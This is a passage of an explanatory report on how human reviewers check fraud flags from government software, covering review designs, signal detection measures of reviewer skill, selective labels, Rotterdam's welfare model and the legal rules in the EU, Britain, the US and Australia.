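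A summary can also leave out the sentence that clears someone, and a reviewer who reads only the summary won't know it is missing. An agency can reduce this risk by withholding the flag from the assistant until it has summarised the file, asking it for the innocent explanation as well as the suspicious one, and linking each statement in the summary to its source document. *AI Watchdog* reviews an experiment in which splitting an AI's data analysis into steps that users could edit helped them check and correct it.

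These precautions work only if people use them. Matschak and colleagues expect that as AI systems take on more of the work, people will tend to decide once whether to delegate a whole process rather than weigh each recommendation. A reviewer who has found 50 summaries accurate may not open the documents behind the 51st.

### Hearing the person before payments stop

The Michigan review found that a claimant often knows the one fact that would settle the case. HMRC asked for that fact only after stopping the payments.

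Asking claimants before stopping their payments costs little. A month's Child Benefit for one child is about £117. If HMRC had given all 23,794 families a month's notice, the 38% it later confirmed as ineligible would have received about £1.1 million more, assuming one child each. The National Audit Office puts the rollout's estimated savings at £60 million, while HMRC had assumed £128 million for the year. Notice would therefore have cost less than 2% of the £60 million. The cost would have been somewhat higher with larger families and slow enquiries. HMRC also had to handle more than 22,500 calls from claimants.

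When HMRC relaunched the checks in March 2026 with a month's notice, it also let parents send their evidence online. Marks told Parliament that HMRC kept the number of enquiries low until it was satisfied that the changes worked, then made the process routine. This gradual introduction was sensible, but HMRC judged the results itself and had no comparison group.

Advance notice makes less sense when the sum is large and the suspect could disappear with it. The Medicare war room suspended an average of about $7 million per provider in 2025. In such cases an agency can stop payment at once and hear the provider's case within days.

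A letter may not count as a hearing, because many people never answer, as happened with Robodebt. An agency that treats silence as an admission has not heard the person's side. It could at least try a phone call and check its own records before it stops payments.

### Power to change the rule

A reviewer who can only decide single cases has to correct a bad rule's errors one at a time. At one case a day, a reviewer would have needed 24 years to reinstate the 5,327 families whom HMRC's payroll check cleared. The National Audit Office found that HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. By late October 2025, HMRC had told The Detail that it now checked employment data before suspending payments.

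In other cases, people who saw the problem had no power to correct it. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. In the Polish job centres, staff changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so at least part of that low figure reflected managers' orders, regardless of what staff thought of the computer's profiles.

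The power to change rules can also do damage. HMRC's managers dropped the payroll check from the first review, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the key decisions. In procurement, a corrupt official could switch off a test that keeps flagging a friend. Reviewers and claimants should therefore be able to trigger a change, but someone else should approve it and try it on a small batch of cases first.

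### How the designs rank

The ranking below reflects how well the evidence shows that a design improves final decisions in work like fraud review.

| Rank | Design | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showing a score with the full file | Randomised child protection trial; test with fraud analysts | Neither took place in a government fraud office |
| 2 | Hearing the person before payments stop | Reversals in Michigan and at HMRC | No controlled comparison |
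| 3 | Power to change a faulty rule | HMRC's payroll check; Robodebt | Managers can also make a rule worse |
| 4 | Judging before seeing the flag | Two experiments with laypeople | The gain faded once they saw wrong advice |
| 5 | Forced pause or written reason | Several experiments with conflicting results | People also reject good advice |
| 6 | Second independent reviewer | Larger teams in the child protection trial | Teams not formed at random |
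| 7 | Caseload limits | Study of medical reminders | No test that varied fraud caseloads |
| 8 | Unmarked cases in the queue | Practice at DWP and in airports | No measured effect on fraud reviewers |

Ranks 2 and 3 rest on case histories that involve real claimants and thousands of reversed decisions. The experiments behind ranks 4 and 5 were better controlled, but participants judged invented crimes and plates of food, and their final decisions improved little or not at all. A reader who trusts only experiments would place ranks 4 and 5 above ranks 2 and 3.

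Giving reviewers the reasons for a score would rank near the bottom of the table if it had its own row, unless the reasons point to something the reviewer can check.

Showing reviewers the software's score saves time, but showing it before they assess the file undermines their independent judgement. A reviewer could record a view of the file and then open the score. Because reviewers tend to become less sure of their first view when the software disagrees, the agency should keep that view on file and send the case to a colleague whenever the reviewer changes from "nothing wrong" to "suspicious" without new evidence.

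## How to tell whether review works

Few of these designs have strong evidence behind them, partly because agencies seldom measure whether their reviewers are right. Agencies can most easily count how many flags reviewers dismiss, but a high dismissal rate does not prove independent judgement, and a low one does not necessarily mean that staff approve whatever the software suggests.

Two hypothetical reviewers each receive the 11,500 flags from the earlier example. One reads the files carefully and accepts 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. The other never opens a file and accepts 21% of the flags at random.

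| | Careful reviewer | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal rate | 79% | 79% |
| True flags accepted | 1,440 | 378 |
| False flags accepted | 970 | 2,037 |
| Share of accepted flags that are false | 40% | 84% |

A manager who sees only the dismissal rate can't tell these two apart.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is a better goal, but the result depends heavily on the comparison. If the agency would otherwise act on every flag, the guesser spares 7,663 honest claimants and looks very useful, but so would a lottery. A fairer test is whether reviewers beat a lottery that dismisses the same share of flags. The careful reviewer does, sparing about 1,070 more honest claimants and catching about 1,060 more irregular claims.

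### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of true flags that a reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false flags that the reviewer accepts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

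c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, d', measures the reviewer's skill. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before accepting a flag, so a stricter reviewer has a higher c.

The careful reviewer has a d' of about 2.1 (0.84 + 1.28) and a c of 0.22. The guesser's two rates are both 21%, which gives a d' of 0 and a c of 0.81.

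Now suppose the careful reviewer gets a new manager who is angry about missed fraud. The reviewer starts to demand less evidence, and c drops to −0.5. With the same skill, the reviewer now accepts 94% of the true flags and 29% of the false ones. The dismissal rate falls from 79% to 61%, and 62% of the accepted flags are false. An outsider might mistake this change for a loss of skill.

These formulas assume that the evidence in honest and irregular files follows two bell curves of equal width. Nobody seems to have checked this for fraud files, so small differences in d' mean little.

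Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection to human oversight in general, arguing that oversight depends on people reliably catching errors. They treat the software's error as the signal, so dismissing a false flag counts as a hit. For the careful reviewer, this leaves d' the same and reverses the sign of c. They also apply the method to unfair outputs, but an agency must first choose a standard of fairness.

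The method can also help diagnose selective adherence. In the earlier example, reviewers accept 10% of the false flags on native-born claimants and 15% of those on immigrants. If they also accept more of the true flags on immigrants (86% against 80%), they are equally skilled at judging both groups but demand less evidence against immigrants. If they accept 80% of the true flags in both groups, d' for immigrants falls to about 1.9, which means they are worse at judging immigrants' files. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, and interpreters or better records may help in the second.

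Benk and Miller tested whether advice from an AI changes people's skill or strictness. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation were less strict than those without AI. Their c was 0.19 lower if they saw only the recommendation and 0.34 lower if they also saw an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were about as strict as those without AI.

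If the careful reviewer's c fell by 0.34, the office would accept about 710 more false flags and 146 more true ones. I would not expect the effect in a fraud office to be the same size as in a word puzzle, but the result shows that testing accuracy alone can miss a change that matters a great deal to claimants. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their evidence for this is weak, because their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about the task than others.

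How strict reviewers should be depends partly on how accurate the software is. In the *Beyond AI advice* (2026) model, leaning towards the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when it is less accurate. An office whose flags are right 16% of the time probably wants strict reviewers, unless missing a fraud is far worse than making a false accusation.

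### Cases nobody investigates

To calculate H and F, the office must know which dismissed flags were true, and it usually doesn't. If it properly investigates all 2,410 accepted flags, it learns that 1,440 were true and 970 false, but the dismissed flags could include 360 true ones or 3,600.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's earlier decisions determine which cases get a label such as "fraud" or "no fraud". The standard example is bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. In medicine the problem has long been known as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Estimates of a test's accuracy can be badly wrong if only some patients, often those whom doctors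 already suspect of having the disease, get the definitive examination.

Counting every uninvestigated case as honest can hide irregular claims. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes Dutch welfare data that labelled people unlawful recipients if a municipality had told them to repay money, and everyone else lawful. In the example, this method would label 1,560 irregular claims as honest, more than the 1,440 that the office caught. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) is more careful. It keeps a third label, "uninvestigated", and gives its simulated expert a 1% chance of calling an honest claim fraudulent.

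Statistics can correct only part of this problem. Suppose a reviewer dismissed a flag because the claimant sounded credible on the phone, and nobody recorded that. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers act on unrecorded information, the data may yield only a range of possible answers. A single estimate requires that the choice of cases depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of case had some chance of being chosen. An agency can meet both conditions by choosing some cases at random.

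### A random re-check

The procedure is simple, though somewhat expensive:

1. Draw 200 of the 9,090 dismissed flags at random, 1,000 of the 88,500 claims that the software never flagged, and 100 of the accepted flags.
2. Give them to investigators who did not make the original decisions, mixed together, without saying which pile a case came from.
3. Investigate each one as thoroughly as an accepted flag, including a call to the claimant or employer where the records leave doubt.
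4. Count the irregular cases in each sample and scale up.

| Sample | Irregular cases expected after a careful reviewer | After a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dismissed flags | 8 | 31 |
| 1,000 unflagged claims | 14 | 14 |
| 100 accepted flags | 60 | 16 |

Eight irregular cases in 200 is 4%, which implies about 364 true flags in the whole dismissed pile and a hit rate of 80%. Because eight is a small number, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 160 to 700, and the hit rate anywhere from 67% to 90%. Those ranges are still narrow enough to identify a reviewer who is guessing. The 14 irregular cases found among unflagged claims imply that the software missed about 1,240 irregular claims, though anything from roughly 700 to 2,100 is plausible.

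The sample measures the office rather than individuals. If 52 reviewers share the work, 200 dismissed flags come to fewer than four each.

Reviewing the 1,200 dismissed and unflagged cases at £310 each would cost about £372,000, a tenth of the cost of reviewing all the flags. Finding the 22 irregular claims among them would save around £106,000. The more serious objection is that 1,178 honest people would face an investigation that nothing in their file justified. An agency can reduce the harm by searching its own records first and leaving payments unchanged during the investigation. I think the reviews are still worth doing, because the same office already troubles 9,700 honest people a year without knowing whether its reviewers protect them.

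A re-check can't correct a mistake that the investigators share, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, so a few cases should go to someone who works from different evidence.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with practical tests. A checklist can record that staff have had training and can press a stop button, but not whether they catch errors. A test that counts the errors reviewers catch in a set time would show this, but it needs specialists and its results may not apply to other offices. Re-checking a random sample of cases avoids some of these problems because it uses the office's own cases and staff.

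### When reviewers' mistakes become training data

Many agencies retrain their models on the results of past reviews. If the office in the example labels every accepted flag "irregular", 970 of its 2,410 examples of irregular claims will be honest. The model then learns what reviewers tend to accept, and it may look very accurate when tested against the same labels.

Counting unchecked people as honest can bias a model even if every investigator is right. Suppose two districts have 10,000 claimants each, and 3% of the claims in both are irregular. Out of habit, the office checks 1,000 people in the north and 500 in the south, picked at random within each district, and finds 30 and 15 irregular claims. If the training data count everyone else as honest, the north looks twice as risky. If the office then divides next year's 1,500 checks in proportion to estimated risk, it will send 1,000 to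 the north again, and the new data will seem to confirm the estimates. If it sends every check to the district with the higher estimate, it will never check the south again. Training the model only on the people the office checked would have given an estimate of 3% for both districts.

*Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop in policing, where more patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests there, whatever the true crime rate. An agency can't avoid the problem by never retraining its system, because fraudsters learn how the system works and change their methods.

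Results also depend on what the label measures. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on the US tax authority, which audits low-income people disproportionately although high earners misreport more. Having a model predict the amount of misreported income instead of the probability of misreporting spread audits much more fairly across incomes.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam built its welfare model with the consultancy Accenture, and the city's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) is unusually frank about the work. The model was trained on past investigations. A case counted as irregular if investigators had reclaimed money or had ended or adjusted the benefit. This label ignored whether the person had meant to cheat, because the data could not always show it.

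The first versions were useless. One predicted perfectly because its data included the outcome of each investigation. After the team removed the outcomes, the next model associated people living in Suriname or Breda with irregularities, most likely because investigators had found out where these people really lived and added it to the file afterwards. The team then wrote a script, called Tardis, to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation.

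The early training data lacked results for people who had never been investigated, and these could not be reconstructed. Between 49% and 61% of the cases in that data were irregular, while random samples had put the rate among all recipients at 10% to 25%. Good results on past cases were therefore weak evidence that the model would work in practice, as with Amsterdam's later model.

In 2017 the city ran a controlled test. It investigated 151 people drawn from the thousand highest scores and 101 picked at random, without telling the investigators which group each person was in.

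| | High scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either | 40.4% | 30.7% |

The team called the pilot a success. The gap in the bottom row could be luck, since chance would produce one that large about one time in eight. The gap in ended benefits is much harder to put down to chance. But the team also found that high scorers more often left welfare for work or study (8% against 3%), so the model may partly have picked out people who were about to leave welfare anyway. The team had asked for at least 300 investigations, but its steering group cut the number to 250.

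The random group's 30.7% is also surprisingly high. An earlier random sample of 771 people found 24.3%, and about the first thousand checks from a later sample, in one part of the city, found 16%. The samples covered different people, but the team also wondered whether investigators had become more willing to reclaim money. A random sample shows how much irregularity an office finds, which can change when its staff change.

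All the high scorers already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of the random group, though an entry could be a full investigation or just a tip. The team warned that the city would keep returning to the same people and overlooking the same groups, and that the model could reinforce itself. It suggested a separate model for people with no record. It also asked whether people with more letters and appointments on file cheated more or were only more likely to get caught, but it could not tell from the data.

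Lighthouse Reports later obtained the version of the model in use in 2020 and 2021, which had 315 inputs. The city retrained the model every year on a mixture of random checks, investigations of particular groups and cases the model had picked. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people. Yet age was the most important input, and young people got higher scores.

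Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The city's audit office had warned about inputs that could discriminate indirectly, and the city executive accepted all the recommendations in Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021). By January 2023 the city was choosing people for review at random. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city planned a new model that would learn only from random checks, and the reviewing officials did not know how each person had been selected.

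Random selection breaks the part of the feedback loop that comes from choosing whom to check. It does not remove any bias in how investigators treat people once they have the file, because they can still see a foreign name. It also provides far fewer irregular cases to learn from. The pilot-era training set had about 13,000, whereas 3,000 random checks at an irregularity rate of 16% would yield only 480.

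### What agencies publish

DWP and Rotterdam have checked some welfare cases at random, and HMRC and Brazil's defence ministry have reported how many flagged cases turned out to be in order. None of them appears to publish how many dismissed flags turned out to be true when someone else investigated them, which is the figure needed to tell careful reviewers from those who guess. DWP is probably closest to having this figure, because its employees already review flagged and random requests for advances without knowing which is which. It would only need a second team to investigate a small random sample of the requests they approved.

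## What the law requires of the human reviewer

An agency can comply with the law without knowing how often its reviewers are right. Most legal rules on fraud flags concern whether a person took part in the decision and what that person knew. Fewer determine whether the claimant gets a hearing before losing any money.

### When a score is the decision

In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply if the person consents, if a contract needs such a decision, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The regulation's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for such a law. A legislature may therefore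 let software decide fraud cases alone, but the person must at least be able to reach a human official, give their side and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it harder for an agency without such a law to escape the ban by having an official sign each decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative report on her. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. But a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, so the Court held that producing the score was already an automated decision. Otherwise the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't have the information SCHUFA used to calculate the score.

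The ruling applies when the decision-maker "draws strongly" on the score, but the Court gave no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that it was not obvious a score could be a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. Later disputes will probably also depend on local figures.

Figures on how often reviewers overrule a program can mislead, as a dismissal rate can, because they don't show whether the reviewers examined each case. In the Polish job centres, where staff hardly ever changed a profile, the program would very likely count as the decision-maker. A fraud office that dismisses most of its flags would seem to be making its own decisions, even if its reviewers dismissed them at random.

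SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations, whereas a benefits agency often produces its own scores. The Dutch justice ministry still reads the ruling broadly. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025), the minister responsible wrote that the steps leading up to a decision can count as automated decision-making, and that a human step is not enough unless it is meaningful.

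### Picking a case for a check

The Dutch tax authority's software applies selection rules to every income tax return. A return that triggers no rule becomes a tax assessment without anyone reading it, while a return that triggers one can go to an official. The government asked the data protection authority how Article 22 applies to this process. The reply, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), addresses flags much more directly than the Court has.

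In the authority's view, picking a return for a manual check is a decision, because any choice a system makes that has consequences for a person counts as one. But it has no legal effect, since it doesn't yet change the taxpayer's legal position. Normally it doesn't affect the person significantly either, because extra questions, a later assessment and a higher chance that a mistake comes to light are ordinary risks of filing a return.

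That changes if the consequences are severe or recur. The authority's examples include an unannounced home visit based only on the selection, a full check of the same person year after year, and a risk label that the agency shares with other bodies. Everyone who scored high in Rotterdam's model already had an entry in the city's fraud records, so on this reading the model raised a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

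An agency may select people by risk without a specific law if it meets five conditions:

1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

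Under the third condition, the official must be able to judge whether the selection was justified in this case, which requires knowing how the selection rule works and how it influences the outcome. If the official doesn't know this, the authority treats the decision as fully automated, which is unlawful unless a specific law allows it. However carefully they read, the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit files without knowing why the program had picked those files would not have counted as human reviewers.

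This is hard to reconcile with designs that hide the flag, as DWP does with Universal Credit advances, because a reviewer who doesn't know why a case was selected can't check whether the reason holds. An agency could perhaps meet both aims by teaching staff how the model works in general and showing them the reason only after they have recorded a first view. The authority did not discuss this.

The advice also bars agencies from selecting people by criteria that nobody can test, such as the weights in a neural network, because those people could not then argue discrimination in court. Dutch law generally lets an agency skip a hearing before a financial decision if a later objection can fully undo the harm. The authority concludes that the software must pick out surprising or relatively large demands that could force someone into irreversible steps, so that the agency can hear that person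 first. This requirement would have covered parents who lost their homes over childcare debts.

The authority then drafted practical guidance for all sectors, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to its *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), people who commented on the draft still wanted to know what a "decision" is and when an effect is significant. The final version, published in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A review like the first one in HMRC's rollout, where staff had little information beyond the match itself, would not meet this requirement.

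### What the person may learn

People subject to an automated decision can also ask how it was made. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing. The Court held that she had a right to a plain-language explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

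*Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a press release, suggests telling people how far a change in the data would have changed the result. In Michigan that would have exposed the mistake, because the agency would have had to write something like "We spread your $6,000 over 13 weeks; if we had put it in the six weeks you worked, there would be no overpayment." A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

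The GDPR guarantees an explanation of a decision only if Article 22 covers it. If an agency adds meaningful human review, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant can lose the right to an explanation. National law may still require one. The Dutch authority holds that a final decision must disclose any risk selection behind it, although an agency may delay the details or make them less specific if they would help people commit fraud.

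Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would have weakened it, according to the campaign network EDRi. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise text dropped the amendments. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own.

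### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the tool to the GDPR's rules for the decision. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the agency that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

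An agency can meet much of what the law requires by giving reviewers a training course and an override button. The temporary workers on HMRC's Child Benefit exercise needed payroll records, and awareness of automation bias would not have helped them. The duty to give reviewers authority and support is more useful, because a court could read it to include time and information.

The duties depend on an annex of high-risk uses, and fraud software fits it unevenly.

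| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim a person's benefit | Yes | The annex lists these decisions |
| Only picking benefit claims for a check | Probably | The act exempts some preparatory tools, but not those that profile people |
| Choosing tax returns for an administrative audit | Generally no | The preamble keeps this work out of the law-enforcement category |
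| Profiling suspects in a criminal fraud investigation | Yes | The annex lists profiling by law enforcement |
| Flagging suspicious tenders | Usually no | The annex has no entry for procurement |

Software that only applies rules written by people is generally not AI under the act. A crude match of two databases can therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a more carefully built machine-learning model, even if the match wrongly stops more people's payments.

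The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU's data protection bodies raised concerns about a delay (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*), but the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The amendment delays the duties for the uses in the table until 2 December 2027. Until then, benefit claimants in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

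### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

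Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The agency may still automate a decision unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records, but must tell the person, let them object and give them access to a human. If a court applied the new law to suspensions like HMRC's and found that staff had no meaningful involvement, HMRC would owe families these safeguards, but the act does not require it to provide them before payments stop.

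DWP issued its October 2026 notice to banks under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025. Banks may not hand over details of a customer's transactions, and an independent reviewer reports on how DWP uses the power. The act is stricter about recovering debts directly from bank accounts. DWP must first notify the account holder and consider any reply, and the account holder can appeal to a tribunal.

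Older rules may matter more to reviewers. When Parliament gives an official a discretion, the official must not "fetter" it by following a policy blindly or hand it to someone Parliament did not authorise. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. An official who defers to in-house software fetters the discretion, and one who defers to an outside developer's product may have delegated it. They expect more lawsuits, though automation bias had not been a major legal concern in any of the countries they examined.

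The argument is weaker for benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A claimant who proves that nobody thought about the case has therefore not necessarily proved the decision unlawful. Zerilli et al. also recommend barring people from interfering with the parts of a task that a machine does much better, but an official who has to exercise discretion can hardly follow that advice for the final decision.

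### The United States

In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The state must tell them its reasons and let them question witnesses, and an impartial official must decide based on the evidence and explain the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, the Court allowed the government to hold the hearing after it stopped payments. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. HMRC's exercise would have done badly on that test, since giving families notice would have cost it little.

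Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, argues that hearings can't control fraud software because they deal with one person at a time, help little if nobody can see how the flag arose, and provide remedies years after the harm. Constitutional due process also binds only the government, although private vendors now run much of the detection. She is right about scale, since appeals resolved few of Michigan's fraud cases. But a hearing before the penalty would have forced Michigan to produce weekly wage records, which it usually didn't have.

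The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is less well known but comes closer to prescribing a good review. An agency that finds a discrepancy by matching federal records generally may not cut a benefit until it has independently verified the information and given the person notice and time to contest it. The agency must confirm the amount of any income and the period in which the person had it, so an average over 13 weeks would not be enough. The act does not cover every match, and matches that use a state's own wage records can fall outside it.

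Health-care providers get less protection. Medicare may suspend a provider's payments on a "credible allegation of fraud", and its regulations list data mining as a possible source. The provider can send a rebuttal, but Medicare doesn't have to give notice before suspending payments. For Medicaid, state officials must review the evidence carefully and judge each case individually before they treat an allegation as credible.

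In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on the federal government's own AI. It covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. A system can qualify even if a person oversees it, so agencies can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, as is possible under Article 22. Agencies must test these systems, train the staff who use them, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a human review. An agency's AI chief can waive these requirements, and they don't bind states running their own unemployment systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* accountability framework (2021) tells auditors to look for defined procedures for human supervision, but it is guidance and not legally binding.

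### Australia after Robodebt

Australia has changed its institutions more than its rules for reviewers. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal that had set aside individual Robodebt debts without publishing its reasons. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant point of law or have significant implications for government policy. If the old tribunal had done this, lawyers and journalists could have seen that its members were rejecting income averaging. The reform also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the appeals system.

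From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when they use software in decisions that could significantly affect people. The rule also covers software that only does something substantially and directly related to the decision, so it should include many fraud flags that an official later reviews. However, it requires only a general notice. The government consulted in late 2024 on a broader legal framework for automated decisions, as the Robodebt inquiry had recommended.

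Requiring a human to make the decision can also hurt the citizen. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his tax debt. The Federal Court held by a majority that the letter was not a decision, because no official had deliberated and reached one, so he could not hold the tax office to it.

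### Whether requiring a reviewer does any good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the proposal and reject it before the agency adopts it.

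The first part of the argument is too strong as a general claim. Child protection workers made better decisions with a score than without one, and Allegheny's staff overruled many false alarms. But these workers had time and information that many fraud reviewers lack, and a law that only requires a person to take part doesn't guarantee that reviewers will have either.

The Dutch rules support the second part, because software that profiles people and acts on the result needs a specific law unless a person meaningfully reviews that result first. The reviewer in effect replaces a vote in parliament, which is nearly the opposite of what Green proposes. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025) records a Dutch MP, Van Nispen, questioning ministers about public bodies' freedom to profile people without specific legislation.

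Defenders of human decisions reply that officials do more than catch errors. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), argues that only human judgement can give people individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits. An official can also listen to a claimant, give reasons and answer for the result. Even if software made fewer mistakes, a claimant could not question it the way *Goldberg* lets a recipient question a witness.

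This reply is convincing for officials who decide on a debt or a penalty, but it barely applies to those who screen flags, who usually don't speak to the claimant or give reasons. The protection it relies on also covers only people who reach a hearing, as Robodebt showed.

Green's proposal is compatible with a right to a hearing, and a fraud office probably needs both. The law already provides much of the right to a hearing. The Dutch draft guidance comes closest to Green's proposal, since it advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output and to test reviewers with planted errors, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Planted errors would yield the evidence Green wants, but the rejection rate alone would not.

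### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer accepts a bad flag, the agency is normally liable to the claimant. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must be able to show that it complied. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people falsely accused through the state's system could sue the state for damages. If a British court finds that an official's discretion was fettered, it will usually cancel the decision, which helps the claimant without punishing the official.

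Inside the agency, blame can fall on the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Fraud reviewers are at risk of this because they sign the decision but have no say over the threshold or the caseload. The Dutch draft guidance warns organisations not to shift responsibility onto the reviewer.

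Removing all personal responsibility would also be a mistake, because Zerilli and his co-authors found signs that people use algorithms more critically when they have to answer for their decisions. Agencies still have to decide which mistakes reviewers should answer for. In the earlier example, each of 52 careful reviewers wrongly accepts about 19 flags a year, so an agency that disciplined people for every such error would punish good reviewers.

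A fairer rule is to hold reviewers responsible for evidence they had and ignored. A reviewer who never opened a payslip in the file that cleared the claimant is at fault, but managers are at fault if they removed the payroll check or told staff to divide a quarter's wages by 13. Australia largely followed this logic after Robodebt. Its Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme. Most of the 12 had already left or retired, which limited the penalties the government could impose.
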